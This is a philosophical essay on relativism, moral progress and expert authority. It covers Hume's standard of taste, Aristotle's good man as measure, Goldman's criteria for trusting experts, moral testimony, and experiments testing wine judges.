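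In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher treats ethics as a social technology. He thinks early humans lived in small bands and were sympathetic enough to stay together, but their sympathies often failed, which caused conflict. They invented rules to deal with these failures, and later generations have kept revising them. A revision is progressive when it makes the rules better at solving the problems they are for. Kitcher then explains moral truth in terms of progress. Roughly, a rule is true if people adopt it in a progressive change and it would last through further progressive changes. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he adds that progress need not be towards a goal. Medicine progresses by overcoming particular diseases, and doctors don't need a picture of perfect health to know that a vaccine is an advance.

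Catherine Wilson, in "Moral Progress Without Moral Realism" (2010), compares changes of moral belief with changes of theory in science. Scientists with a better theory can persuade their colleagues that it is superior to its rivals, and they may then come to call it true. Wilson argues that people can recognise superior moral beliefs in a similar way, and can speak of moral truths, without supposing there is a moral reality for those beliefs to match.

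The obvious objection to both accounts is that a community can change in the direction it chose without making progress. A community that values purity above everything might drive out one minority after another, count each expulsion as a success, and write a history in which its ancestors were lax. If a change counts as progress whenever the people who come after it approve of it, this community has progressed.

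Kitcher has an answer, because he doesn't let later approval decide what counts as progress. On his account, moral rules are for dealing with failures of sympathy, and expulsions make those failures worse. His later book also asks what people would agree on if everyone affected took part, with accurate information and concern for one another. The exiles would have to be included, and they would hardly agree to their own expulsion. There is therefore good reason to say that the community has not progressed by Kitcher's standard. But the community may ask why it should care what moral rules were originally for. People first used fire for warmth and cooking, and nobody thinks that a potter misuses it. Kitcher can correctly reply that people who live together still face failures of sympathy, but a community that has expelled everyone it dislikes may sincerely prefer its own solution.

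Wilson's comparison with science has a similar difficulty. Astronomers who dispute a theory can test it against the next eclipse, and they agree beforehand that a wrong prediction would count against it. People who disagree about loyalty or purity often also disagree about what would count as a failure.

### Keeping "better" and giving up "truer"

Few of these philosophers reach Protagoras's conclusion. James and Kitcher explain truth by what works, or by progress, so they also count a lasting improvement in belief as a gain in truth. Blackburn lets Pavel say that his second verdict is better and truer than his first. All three have to give up Protagoras's claim that nobody thinks falsely. Pavel would be relieved to do the same, since he is sure that he was wrong about Ilse.

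A plain expressivist about taste and morals can call one judgement better than another without calling it truer. She can prefer Pavel's second verdict because she admires the way he reached it, and decline to call either verdict true. She also avoids Protagoras's dilemma about "better", because she doesn't say that her preference is true for her and false for someone else. But she has to accept that calling one judgement better than another is taking sides. Quasi-realists have to accept this too, though they talk more like realists. They also have to explain what it means to suspect that one's deepest standards are wrong.

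An expert's authority then depends partly on what other people admire. A pianist who lost the competition can accept Pavel's second verdict if she too wants jurors to listen without knowing who is playing. If Ilse's father thinks that a teacher should stand by his pupils, Pavel can't cite any fact about who played best that would oblige him to agree. But Pavel can ask him whether he would still think so if the other pianist's teacher had been on the jury.

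## The good judge as the standard in Aristotle and Hume

Pavel and Ilse's father disagree about what makes a good juror, and an expressivist can only side with one of them. Aristotle and David Hume thought they could do more than take sides. Both made the good judge's response the standard for everyone else, and both compared the good judge to a healthy person, who can judge the taste of food better than someone with a fever.

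### Aristotle's reply to Protagoras

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle gives the case for Protagoras before answering it. The same thing tastes sweet to some people and bitter to others, and counting how many people hold each view can't show who is right. If everyone were ill or mad except for two or three people, the majority would think those two or three were the ill or mad ones.

Aristotle answers that not everything that appears is true. He allows that a sense may never be wrong about its own object, such as colour for sight, but says that an appearance is not the same as a sensation. He then points out that nobody behaves as if it were an open question whether things are as they seem to the healthy or to the sick, or to people awake or asleep. A man in Libya who dreams one night that he is in Athens doesn't set off for the concert hall. Aristotle also borrows Plato's example that a physician's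 opinion on whether a patient will recover carries more weight than an ignorant man's. His version is a weaker objection to restricted relativism than Socrates' was, because recovery isn't a perceptual quality.

The argument from behaviour shows that Protagoras's followers trust healthy people over sick ones, but not that they are right to. Some of them asked who is to judge which people are healthy. Aristotle compares this to asking whether we are now asleep or awake, and complains that such people want a proof of everything, including the starting points of proof. His impatience is reasonable in the case of fever, since a sick man usually has symptoms besides a bitter taste in his mouth.

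In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1999, in W. D. Ross's translation), Aristotle extends the comparison from healthy people to good ones. He asks whether people wish for what is good or for what seems good to them. If they wish only for what is good, then a man who chooses badly didn't wish for what he chose. If they wish for what seems good, then nothing is worth wishing for by nature, and what is worth wishing for can be opposite for different people. Aristotle replies that the good is what is truly worth wishing for, although each person wishes for what seems good to him. For a good person these are the same, just as the truly wholesome things are those that suit a healthy body. A good person therefore sees the truth in each kind of case and is, so to speak, its standard and measure.

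Later in the same work Aristotle applies this to pleasure. Sweet things taste different to a man with a fever than to a healthy man, and in all such matters Aristotle takes things to be as they appear to the good man. If someone with a ruined character enjoys what a good man finds disgusting, it is pleasant only to him and to people in his condition.

Aristotle replaces "every man is the measure" with "the good man is the measure", but he still agrees with Protagoras that food that tastes bitter to a sick man is bitter for him. He adds that food is bitter without qualification only if it tastes bitter to someone in good condition. So he can say that the healthy man's perception is truer, and not only better, as Protagoras held.

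In another book of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle claims that the same thing never tastes sweet to one person and the opposite to another unless one of them has a damaged organ. He treats good and bad, and beautiful and ugly, in the same way. His claim is false even of flavours, since coriander tastes of soap to some healthy people. The same dishes also tasted different to Leon after his diet, though his tongue was as healthy as before.

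It is harder still to say who is in good moral condition. Ilse's father thinks loyalty to one's pupils is part of being good, so he will pick a different measure from Pavel. Aristotle argues elsewhere in the *Ethics* that human beings have a characteristic function, living by reason, and that a good person performs it well. But this answer only helps people who accept his account of what human beings are for.

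### Hume on sentiment and absurd comparisons

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), looks for a standard without assuming that human beings have a purpose. He begins with a view close to Protagoras's. Opinions refer to something beyond themselves, so if a thousand people hold different opinions on the same subject, only one is correct. A sentiment, such as the pleasure someone takes in a poem, refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand different sentiments about the same poem are all correct. On this view, beauty exists only in the mind, and looking for real beauty is as fruitless as looking for real sweetness or bitterness.

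Hume thinks common sense also supports the view that some tastes are better than others. Anyone who claimed that John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, was Milton's equal in genius, or that Bunyan was Addison's equal in elegance, would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. People forget the principle that all tastes are equal when one work is much better than another, though they accept it when the two are close in quality.

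Not all of Hume's examples have held up. Hardly anyone reads Ogilby now, but many readers would put Bunyan well above Addison. This doesn't refute Hume, since he relies on admiration that lasts, but it shows that a well-read man can think a comparison absurd when it isn't.

Hume looks for a standard in what has pleased people. He thinks the rules of composition are general observations about what pleases in all countries and ages, and that nobody could work them out by pure reasoning. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago, and readers in Paris and London still admire him. Hume infers that certain qualities please people because of how human minds are made, and that when those qualities fail to please someone, there is some defect in him or in his circumstances. A man with a fever wouldn't insist on his own verdict about flavours, nor would a man with jaundice about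 colours. Hume adds that we call the colour an object has in daylight, to a healthy eye, its true colour, even if colours exist only in the senses, and that true beauty can depend on human minds in the same way.

### What the key in the barrel proves

According to Hume, many people miss beauty because they lack delicacy, and he illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza says that two of his kinsmen once tasted a barrel of wine that was supposed to be excellent. One said it was good except for a slight taste of leather. The other also thought it good but noticed a taste of iron. People laughed at both until someone emptied the barrel and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

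Hume defines delicacy of taste as having organs so fine that nothing escapes them and so exact that they perceive every ingredient. By this definition, the kinsmen in his wine-tasting story show less delicacy than he suggests, because each missed what the other tasted. But both noticed more than the people who laughed at them. Experiments can test whether professional tasters do as well.

Each kinsman also made two claims. The man who mentioned leather said that he could taste it and that the wine would have been better without it. The key supports the first claim, but nothing found in the barrel supports the second. Some wine drinkers today praise a note of leather in an old red wine. If one of the people laughing had said "Yes, I taste it too, and I like it", the key would not have shown that he was wrong.

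Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, also finds a link missing between tasting leather and judging the quality of the wine. He thinks that Hume supplies it with the rules of art, which Hume himself compares to the key. Hume describes how a good critic could use a rule to silence a bad one:

1. The good critic states an accepted principle about what makes a work better or worse.
2. He gives examples in which the bad critic feels the effect of the principle himself.
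3. He shows that the same principle applies to the work they disagree about, where the bad critic felt nothing.
4. The bad critic has to conclude that the fault is in himself.

Windsor imagines a man and a woman arguing about Caravaggio in the National Gallery in London. The man points out that in *The Supper at Emmaus* the far hand of the disciple with outstretched arms is too large, and the woman has to admit that she hadn't noticed. If this happens with painting after painting, she has good reason to think that his taste is more delicate than hers. But Windsor grants that Hume's conclusion is too strong, because odd proportions may be a fault in an Italian baroque painting but not in a cubist one.

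This method is fairer than an appeal to authority, since the bad critic's own feelings supply the evidence in step 2. But if he likes the large hand, he can say that the principle doesn't hold for him in this case, and Hume would have to take him seriously if enough other people liked it too. Hume says of the poet Ariosto that if the parts critics call faults are found to please, they aren't faults, and the critics' rule is wrong.

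### True judges and blameless differences

Delicacy is one of five qualities that Hume requires in a critic. He describes what goes wrong without each of them.

| Quality | A critic who lacks it |
|---|---|
| Delicacy | Responds only to the coarser qualities of a work |
| Practice | Judges with confusion and hesitation |
| Comparison | Admires trivial beauties |
| Freedom from prejudice | Has feelings distorted by friendship, rivalry or the habits of his own country |
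| Good sense | Misses beauties of design and reasoning |

Hume calls people with all five qualities true judges and says that their joint verdict is "the true standard of taste and beauty". He admits that they are rare, but insists that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact. Pavel's first verdict on Ilse is an example, because people could see that he had favoured his own pupils for six years without knowing who played best. Hume would have told him to forget the friendship and think of himself as "a man in general".

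Hume thinks that two sources of disagreement among good critics are blameless. One is temperament. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and trying to feel as he did at another age would be pointless. The other is the manners and opinions of one's own time and country. French and English audiences don't enjoy Terence's *Andria*, he says, because the woman at the centre of the plot never appears on stage. No standard could settle such disagreements. Hume therefore accepts what Kölbel calls faultless disagreement, but only between people whose faculties are sound.

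Hume doesn't extend this tolerance to morals. If a poem describes vicious behaviour without condemning it, he counts that as a real deformity and says he neither can nor should enter into the poet's feelings. An ancient Greek critic might have called this refusal the prejudice that Hume told critics to give up.

Hume's theory depends largely on the distinction between a defect and a blameless difference. A man who prefers Ogilby to Milton and a man who prefers Ovid to Tacitus are both reporting what they enjoy. Hume condemns only the first preference, because he expects to find a defect that explains it, such as a lack of practice. It is less clear what he should say about a man who has read Milton and Ogilby carefully for years, has no discoverable prejudice, and still prefers Ogilby. Hume can say the preference proves that the man lacks delicacy, but he is then using the preference as evidence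 of the defect that was meant to explain it.

### Evidence of merit or source of merit

When Aristotle calls the good man a measure, or Hume calls the judges' verdict a standard, they could mean either of two things. Good judges may detect a value that is there anyway, as a thermometer measures the temperature of water, and then they can be wrong, just as a thermometer can be inaccurate. Or their judgement may define what is valuable, as the length of a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre from 1889 to 1960, and then they cannot be wrong, just as the bar could not be the wrong length for a metre.

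On the evidence reading, good judges approve of a poem because it is good, so their approval is a sign of its merit. On the constitution reading, the poem is good because they approve of it. Aristotle's good man sees the truth about what is worth wishing for, which fits the evidence reading. His account of pleasure is closer to the constitution reading, because it is hard to see how a thing could be pleasant if no one in good condition enjoyed it.

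Hume's story of the wine-tasting kinsmen favours the reading on which good judges' verdicts are evidence of merit. The key with its leather thong was in the barrel before anyone tasted the wine, and Hume says the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the barrel. He also says certain qualities in objects are fitted by nature to produce feelings of beauty. But people could find the iron and leather without tasting the wine, and merit isn't an ingredient they could find that way. To check whether the leather made the wine worse, they can only consult more drinkers.

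Other passages favour the constitution reading, especially the one in which Hume calls the joint verdict the standard itself. Galgut (2012), in *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, compares true judges to judges in certain common-law traditions. A common-law court's ruling becomes part of the law, although the court must respect earlier rulings and a higher court may overrule it. According to Windsor, Galgut thinks that the verdicts of true judges largely constitute the rules of art. Windsor objects that we can't then use those rules to identify the true judges.

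Suppose that all the best critics of one generation dislike a composer because they have heard his music only on badly tuned instruments. On the evidence reading, they were wrong, and later critics with better instruments can correct them. On the constitution reading, the music seems to have been bad until critics heard it on better instruments and changed their verdict. A defender of the constitution reading could reply that only verdicts reached in good conditions count. But then the merit of the music depends on how people would respond in those conditions, whatever the critics of that generation said.

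The best interpretation of Hume seems to be that merit is a work's fitness to please human beings in a sound state, so it depends on human minds in general but not on the verdict of any particular group of critics. This interpretation also gives him a better version of what Protagoras wanted to say. A reader's boredom with *Paradise Lost* is not false, because sentiments refer to nothing beyond themselves. A true judge's pleasure in the poem is no truer than that boredom, but it is better evidence of the poem's fitness to please. Hume doesn't strictly maintain that sentiments can't be false, since he also says that we may call a defective critic's sentiment erroneous. However, if the true judge says that the poem is fitted to please, her statement can be true or false.

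### The charge of circularity

Critics have accused Hume of defining good art by good judges and good judges by good art. Windsor quotes Peter Kivy's version of the charge, which runs as follows:

1. Good works of art are works that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are critics with the five qualities.
3. Critics with the five qualities are critics who approve good works of art.

Kivy tried to break the circle by arguing that only practice and comparison require us to know already which works are good. We can test people's good sense and freedom from prejudice on other subjects. He thought we could recognise delicacy of taste from a person's general emotional sensitivity, since Hume says the two are much alike. Windsor agrees about good sense and prejudice but not about delicacy. Hume recommends cultivating a delicate taste to people whose emotions are too easily stirred, which suggests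 that such people often lack one.

Jeffrey Wieand defended Hume differently. He argued that true judges' verdicts might *make* works good even if we can only identify those judges by already knowing which works are good. Windsor replies that if we had no way to identify the judges, we would have no reason to believe a standard existed.

Windsor's own solution starts from works that have lasted. We can tell that these works are good from their long and widespread popularity, without consulting true judges. Critics derive the rules of art from them, and the rules show who has delicate taste. True judges can then assess works that the rules don't cover. They can also say how good a work is as a whole, whereas the rules apply only to individual merits and faults.

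This removes the logical circle, provided that lasting popularity doesn't depend on true judges, but Hume himself gives a reason to think it might. He says that people of delicate taste gain influence over others, so that their enthusiasms generally predominate, and that every convert to a great writer makes further converts. Windsor discusses the similar case of Caravaggio, who fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered his reputation only in the early twentieth. People often credit the recovery to a single critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter who starts the admiration, as long as it becomes general and lasts.

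That is enough to escape the charge, but it weakens the evidence. If ten thousand people admire Homer because their schoolmasters did, their admiration adds little evidence to that of the schoolmasters. Hume would say that posterity and foreigners soon see through a reputation that rests on authority. Admiration counts for more when it arises among people with different teachers. But Hume's examples come almost entirely from Greece, Rome and modern Europe, where generations of readers learned from the same classical authors.

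Hume thinks everyone will agree that these five qualities are valuable in a critic. Windsor doubts it, noting that the art critic Clement Greenberg refused to study a painting at length before judging it, and that some dance music may be best appreciated while intoxicated. He suggests revising Hume's account to allow for many "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own principles and good judges. This is more plausible than a single standard for all art, but it reduces the judges' authority. An expert on opera can tell another opera lover that he has missed something, but not that he should have gone to the opera instead of a nightclub.

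### Levinson's question

A reader who loves ballads and thrillers and has never finished *Paradise Lost* may accept that true judges exist and that they prefer Milton, and still ask why he should care. In a 2002 paper subtitled "The Real Problem", Jerrold Levinson argued that this question, rather than circularity, was the real problem with Hume's essay.

Levinson's answer also starts from masterpieces. They have kept rewarding people in very different times and places, so it is reasonable to suppose that they have great artistic value, by which he means roughly a capacity to give experiences worth having for their own sake. Ideal critics, his name for true judges, are the people who can fully appreciate masterpieces. Their enjoyment of a less famous work is a sign that it has a similar capacity. The man with the ballads should therefore care what they enjoy, because he is probably missing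 experiences he would find more rewarding than the ones he has.

The critic is then something like the vintner, who can tell a customer what he will enjoy, except that she predicts what he would enjoy if he first became more like her. Her prediction may well be correct but, as in Leon's case, that wouldn't show that the new taste was better. Nor would the fact that she has tried both ballads and Milton, because Leon had tried both ways of eating.

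Hume makes the comparison harder still, because he says that someone used to the finest works feels pain at greatly inferior ones, and that only a person familiar with better things would call a common ballad harsh. Someone who trains his taste may therefore stop enjoying ballads. Levinson has to claim that what this person gains is worth more than what he loses, and the critic's pleasure in Milton isn't enough to establish that.

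Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, also objects to the loss. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust, the painter Giorgio Morandi and the band Radiohead, and is fairly indifferent to Mozart and Monet. Oscar, an ideal critic, urges him to perfect his sensibility so that he can enjoy everything of aesthetic value. Levinson had worried that people who followed such advice would all end up with the same taste. Riggle doesn't see why that would matter, and says he wouldn't mind if every city contained someone who shared his taste. Riggle thinks Oliver has reason to fear losing his attachment to the works he loves, which are part of his sense of who he is.

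Riggle adds that beauty often makes people less interested in seeking more of it. The American painter Charles Burchfield wrote that he loved the country around his home and did not envy the Italians their skies. An ideal critic would have to appreciate Italian skies too, along with death metal and ball gowns, and Riggle doubts that anyone could love so many different things. A critic who loved none of them would lack something Riggle considers part of a healthy sensibility. Riggle admits that his arguments aren't conclusive and allows that people should sometimes give up an attachment, for example when it depends on a failure to perceive or understand something.

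These objections count against the idea that everyone should try to become a true judge, but much less against listening to one. Oliver can ask Oscar which of Schubert's piano sonatas to try first, and go back to Radiohead if he doesn't like the sonata. But he has a reason to ask only if he would like to hear something new. The man with his ballads may not want anything new, and then Levinson can tell him only that he is probably missing something.

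## How a lay person can recognise an expert, and when to defer

Oliver can follow Oscar's advice about Schubert at little risk, because he would lose only half an hour to a dull sonata. A patient who listens to the wrong adviser may lose much more. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says that if a doctor and a cook had to compete before boys, or men as foolish as boys, over which of them understands wholesome and harmful food, the doctor would starve to death.

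### The doctor and the cook

Many commentators call the cook a pastry cook. In *Socrates on Cookery and Rhetoric*, Möbus argues that this is a mistranslation, because the Greek word means someone who prepares *opson*, which was anything people ate with their bread, from olives to fish. Unlike cakes, *opson* was a necessary part of the diet, since people cannot live on bread alone. On her reading, Socrates objects to cooks who make food as pleasant as possible without caring whether it does the diner any good, but he has nothing against tasty food itself.

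In the *Gorgias*, Socrates calls cookery flattery and denies that it is an art, partly because it ignores what is best and partly because the cook can't explain why his dishes have the effects they do. In the *Theaetetus*, he allows that a cook can foresee how much a guest will enjoy dinner. The two passages are compatible, since long experience could teach a cook what guests like without teaching him what the food does to them. According to *Plato on Democracy and Expertise*, Plato denied that there is an art of giving people what they think they want because he thought their beliefs about this were changeable and unrelated to objective reality. The paper adds that he could hardly have known how well mathematics can handle variable data. A soft-drinks company can now measure quite precisely how much sugar its customers like, but those measurements don't show whether the drink is good for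 them.

Plato's Socrates returns to the cook when he predicts his own trial. He says he would be like a doctor whom a cook prosecutes before a jury of children. The cook would tell the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them drink bitter draughts, while the cook gave them plenty of nice things. The doctor could truthfully answer only that he did it all for their health, and the children would shout him down.

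The children's approval can't show who is the better judge of food, because it depends on how the treatment felt. A bitter drink tastes the same whether it cures or poisons, so they would convict a good doctor and a quack alike. If the doctor won them over with a charming speech, his acquittal would show only that he, like the cook, knew how to please them.

The children on the jury do want to be well. Socrates gets Polus to agree that people who take medicine want health, not the medicine itself. The doctor is therefore offering what the children already want, but they can't see how bitter medicine will make them well. They also have some reason to be suspicious, because for centuries doctors bled patients when a good meal would have helped them more. The jury would be no wiser to trust everyone who says he is hurting them for their own good than to trust everyone who feeds them.

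### Only a doctor can test a doctor

Plato (1927), in *Charmides*, gives an argument that the jury could never tell a doctor from a pretender. Socrates and Critias are discussing whether there is a "science of science", a knowledge of knowledge itself, and whether someone who had it could tell what other people know without sharing their expertise. Socrates argues that he couldn't:

1. A doctor's knowledge is about health and disease.
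2. To find out whether a man is a doctor, you have to ask whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether he treats patients correctly.
3. Nobody can answer those questions without knowing medicine.
4. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender, just as other craftsmen can recognise people of their own craft.

If this is right, it is most discouraging for the people who most need an expert. Someone with a poor ear who wanted to improve it would already need a good ear to choose a teacher. Hume's true judges would likewise have trouble getting anyone else to recognise them as true judges.

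Line 3 is the weak point. A patient who knows no medicine can usually tell when his fever has gone, even though he can't say which drug will bring it down.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, begins from the *Charmides* and asks how a novice can justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other, when he has no time to become an expert himself. By an expert, Goldman means someone with an unusually large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions with them. Protagoras would reject this definition, and so would anyone who thinks that judgements of taste are neither true nor false. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

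- the arguments that the two experts give
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and other credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' past track records

A novice usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but when two experts disagree, he may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's manner is least trustworthy where people will pay for a good one, as they did in the days of the sophists.

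A lay person can often check a critic's argument more easily than a scientist's, since anyone can look at the disciple's hand in the Caravaggio. But a critic who says the hand spoils the painting is no more likely to be right for arguing it fluently.

The agreement of other experts seems like stronger evidence, but Goldman shows that it may be worth nothing. Suppose a surveyor, X, says that a roof will leak within a year. Call this claim H, and suppose X would say so 80% of the time if H were true and 20% of the time if it were false. His report then multiplies the odds of H by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If a second surveyor, Y, agrees, his report multiplies them again by

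P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If Y is as reliable as X and examined the roof independently, his agreement multiplies the odds by 4 again. A novice who began with even odds should be 80% confident after hearing X and about 94% after hearing both. But if Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when he is right, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither Y's agreement nor that of a thousand such followers adds anything. Y's agreement can still count if he didn't work alone, provided he looked hard for mistakes in X's report and would have spoken up if he had found one.

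In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about followers holds in general. He finds the formal argument for it and the examples unconvincing. If many sensible people have chosen to follow an expert after watching him work, their choice is evidence that he is reliable, even if they now repeat whatever he says.

Evaluative judgements raise a deeper difficulty about relying on agreement among experts. A second surveyor's opinion of a roof counts as evidence because the state of the roof affects what he believes. Goldman points out that if scientists' beliefs came entirely from negotiation with other scientists, as some sociologists of science seem to hold, their agreement could never be evidence for a theory. Someone who thinks there are no facts about artistic merit has to say the same about critics. If fifty critics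 independently love a film, that may show that people like them will enjoy it, but it can't be evidence that the film is good unless its being good could have affected their responses.

Credentials also depend on agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A wine diploma may show that its holder can identify a grape, which anyone can check against the label. It may also show that she ranks wines roughly as her teachers do, but the label doesn't show whether the teachers' rankings are right.

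Evidence of bias carries over much better. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use that evidence without knowing anything about cancer, just as a concert-goer can notice Pavel's favouritism without an ear for the piano. But an unbiased juror may still judge badly, and Goldman warns that a whole profession can share a bias that outsiders can't easily detect.

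### What a critic's track record would be

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and he uses them to answer the *Charmides*. Almost nobody today could work out whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, people who know no astronomy can infer that she knows something they don't. Similarly, a car owner who doesn't know what is wrong with his engine can tell whether it runs after the mechanic has finished. Lucky guesses are unlikely when there are thousands of possible answers, such as all the drugs a doctor could choose from. Once a novice has verified a few experts this way, he has some reason to trust the people they train and recommend.

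The children could test their doctor this way if they remembered who had recovered from earlier illnesses. But Goldman admits that novices often can't find out the record of the person in front of them. A juror isn't free to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

A critic's record is harder to define. Suppose a reviewer has praised twenty first novels. Someone has to decide which of them were good before anyone can count her successes. If we go by other critics' opinions, her record shows that she agrees with them, and if we go by sales, it shows that she understands the market. A reader could count the novels he enjoyed, which would be useful to him but would show only that she can predict what he likes.

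Goldman's mechanic avoids this problem because he and the customer agree about what a working car does. Doctors and patients usually agree about what recovery is, too. Leon can therefore trust his physician's record with blood pressure, but that record isn't evidence of how much blood pressure matters.

### Accepting a moral verdict on trust

Some philosophers think it would be wrong, or at least odd, to accept certain judgements on another person's word, even if that person is a reliable judge. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives the example of someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody objects if he trusts a friend about whether animals can suffer. It seems different if the friend says only that eating animals is wrong, and he believes her and acts on it without asking why. Hills calls a bare verdict like this pure moral testimony.

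Hills argues that a lack of moral knowledge would not explain why deferring to a friend on a moral question seems odd. If there were no moral knowledge to pass on, the sensible response would be to stop making moral judgements, but people who refuse to defer want to make up their own minds. A relativist can explain the oddness slightly better by saying that the friend's verdict is true by her standards but may not be true by those of the person she advises. That would explain why people distrust advice from those with different values, but not why they should hesitate to defer to a friend who shares their own.

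Hills's own explanation is that a verdict alone doesn't give a person moral understanding. To understand why something is wrong, a person must be able to follow an explanation of it and give one in his own words. He must also be able to draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the reasons when given the conclusion, and do both in similar new cases. Someone who knows only that his friend condemns eating meat can't work out from that whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too. People acquire these abilities by practice, much as they learn to swim, so testimony can't usually provide them.

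According to Hills, understanding matters for more than getting the next case right. If a shopkeeper gives the correct change only because somebody told him to, he does the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right, so his action lacks what she calls moral worth. A virtuous person sees those reasons for herself. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* connects this ideal with Aristotle's remark that the good person is a measure of what is true.

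The objection is fair, but it leaves plenty of room for deference. Hills allows that people who judge badly may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post, grants that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, but points out that this makes relying on it less than ideal rather than bad. It also doubts that a person would understand more by ignoring reliable advice, since someone who refuses to listen to a friend may end up with neither knowledge nor understanding. *A plea for moral deference* goes further and rejects the consensus that there is something wrong with deferring.

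Others think the contrast between being told and understanding is too sharp. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when the two people work through a question together. In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) similarly distinguishes transmission, which gives second-hand knowledge, from propagation, a way of teaching that gives first-hand knowledge. For example, a friend who explains what happens on farms and asks the listener what he makes of it can help him understand the issue for himself.

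Karen Jones, whom Hills quotes, makes the most persuasive case for deferring. Her example is Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism and racism but is bad at recognising them. He can spot flagrant instances, and he can sometimes see subtler ones once someone explains them. When women he knows call a man sexist and he can't see why, Jones thinks he should be willing to take their word for it. If he waited until he understood, he would go on misjudging people, and his mistakes would harm others.

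### Taste at second hand

Many philosophers hold a similar view about beauty, that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object. Richard Wollheim called this the "acquaintance principle". It explains why "It's a beautiful film, but I haven't seen it" sounds wrong, while "It's a long film, but I haven't seen it" doesn't.

People book holidays in towns they have only heard are beautiful, and they seem to believe what they have heard. A defender of aesthetic testimony can say that calling a film beautiful merely suggests that the speaker has seen it, and that saying "I'm told it's beautiful" removes the suggestion. On this view, someone who relies on a critic can know that a film is good without having enjoyed it, though he probably wanted to know because he hoped to enjoy it.

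Whether a critic's word can give a lay person knowledge that a film is good depends on what merit is. If Hume is right about merit, a good critic's verdict is evidence of it. If a film is good only relative to each viewer's taste, the lay person also needs to know how closely his taste resembles the critic's.

A lay person judging between critics is in one respect better off than Goldman's novice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes assessing the disputed issue oneself from assessing the experts, and agrees that the first is very unpromising when the experts have training the novice lacks. But someone who hears two critics disagree about a film can go and see it. He may miss things they noticed, though perhaps fewer once they have told him what to look for.

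### Authority over facts, forecasts and values

Leon's physician tells him that salt is raising his blood pressure, that he will enjoy less salty food after two months, and that he will be better off for the change. In the first statement she claims authority about facts relevant to his decision, in the second about what he will later perceive, and in the third about the value of the result.

The arguments strongly support the first claim. Leon can rely on her training and her record with other patients, and even Hills does not object to trusting other people about facts that bear on a moral question. Critics can have this authority too, for instance about how a painter achieved an effect or what a composer borrowed.

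The prediction argument supports her forecast about his palate, and that forecast is the easiest of the three to check. Leon doesn't need medical knowledge to tell whether his soup tastes good in two months, so the problem raised in the *Charmides* doesn't arise. Before he starts the diet, he can ask what happened to other people who liked salt as much as he does.

Experts' authority on questions of value has much weaker support. None of Goldman's five kinds of evidence can establish it unless the lay person already accepts a standard for measuring the expert's success. But people often do share a standard and differ only in how well they apply it, as Peter and the women do. Each time they explained a case and he came to see that they were right, he gained evidence, by his own standard, that they were reliable. This track record gives him good reason to believe them in the next case, when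 he can't see for himself that they are right.

Leon has no comparable evidence to rely on when his physician says that a few more years of life are worth more than salted fish on Fridays. He can reasonably ask her what those years are likely to be like, since she has watched many patients live through similar ones, and then decide for himself whether he agrees.

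## What tests of trained judges show

A novice who can't check an expert's track record may be able to rely on someone else's test of the expert. Researchers have tested wine judges and moral philosophers by hiding information from them, serving the same wine more than once or changing the order of questions. Most of the results reflect poorly on the experts. But the tests measure different abilities, and a judge can have one without the others.

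| Ability | A way to test it | What a judge who passes may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Telling things apart | Ask which of three glasses holds a different wine | A steady preference for either wine |
| Repeating one's own verdict | Serve the same wine several times, unannounced | A verdict that anyone else shares |
| Agreeing with other experts | Compare several judges' scores | An opinion formed independently of theirs |
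| Resisting irrelevant influence | Change the order or wording and ask again | A good opinion to hold on to |

Hume's critic needs all four, since he must be delicate and unprejudiced, and his verdict must agree with those of other true judges. But all four together are not enough for good judgement. A panel that always gave the gold medal to the sweetest wine could pass every test in the table. Failing a test is more informative than passing, because a judge who gives the same wine a different score each time can't be a reliable guide to its merit, whatever merit is.

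### Telling wines apart

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes several experiments in which Weil tested whether drinkers can tell a good wine from a lesser one. He gave each taster three samples, two of one wine and one of another, and asked which was different. Someone who guesses will be right a third of the time. In the experiment comparing a good vintage with a bad one, 41% of tasters were right, and in the one comparing a producer's reserve and regular bottlings of the same year, 40% were. In both experiments one wine cost roughly ten times as much as the other.

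These figures slightly overstate the tasters' ability, because they include lucky guesses. If a share *d* of the tasters can tell the wines apart and everyone else guesses, the share of right answers is *d* + (1 − *d*)/3. A score of 41% then gives a *d* of about 0.12, and 40% gives 0.10, so only about one taster in ten could tell the wines apart.

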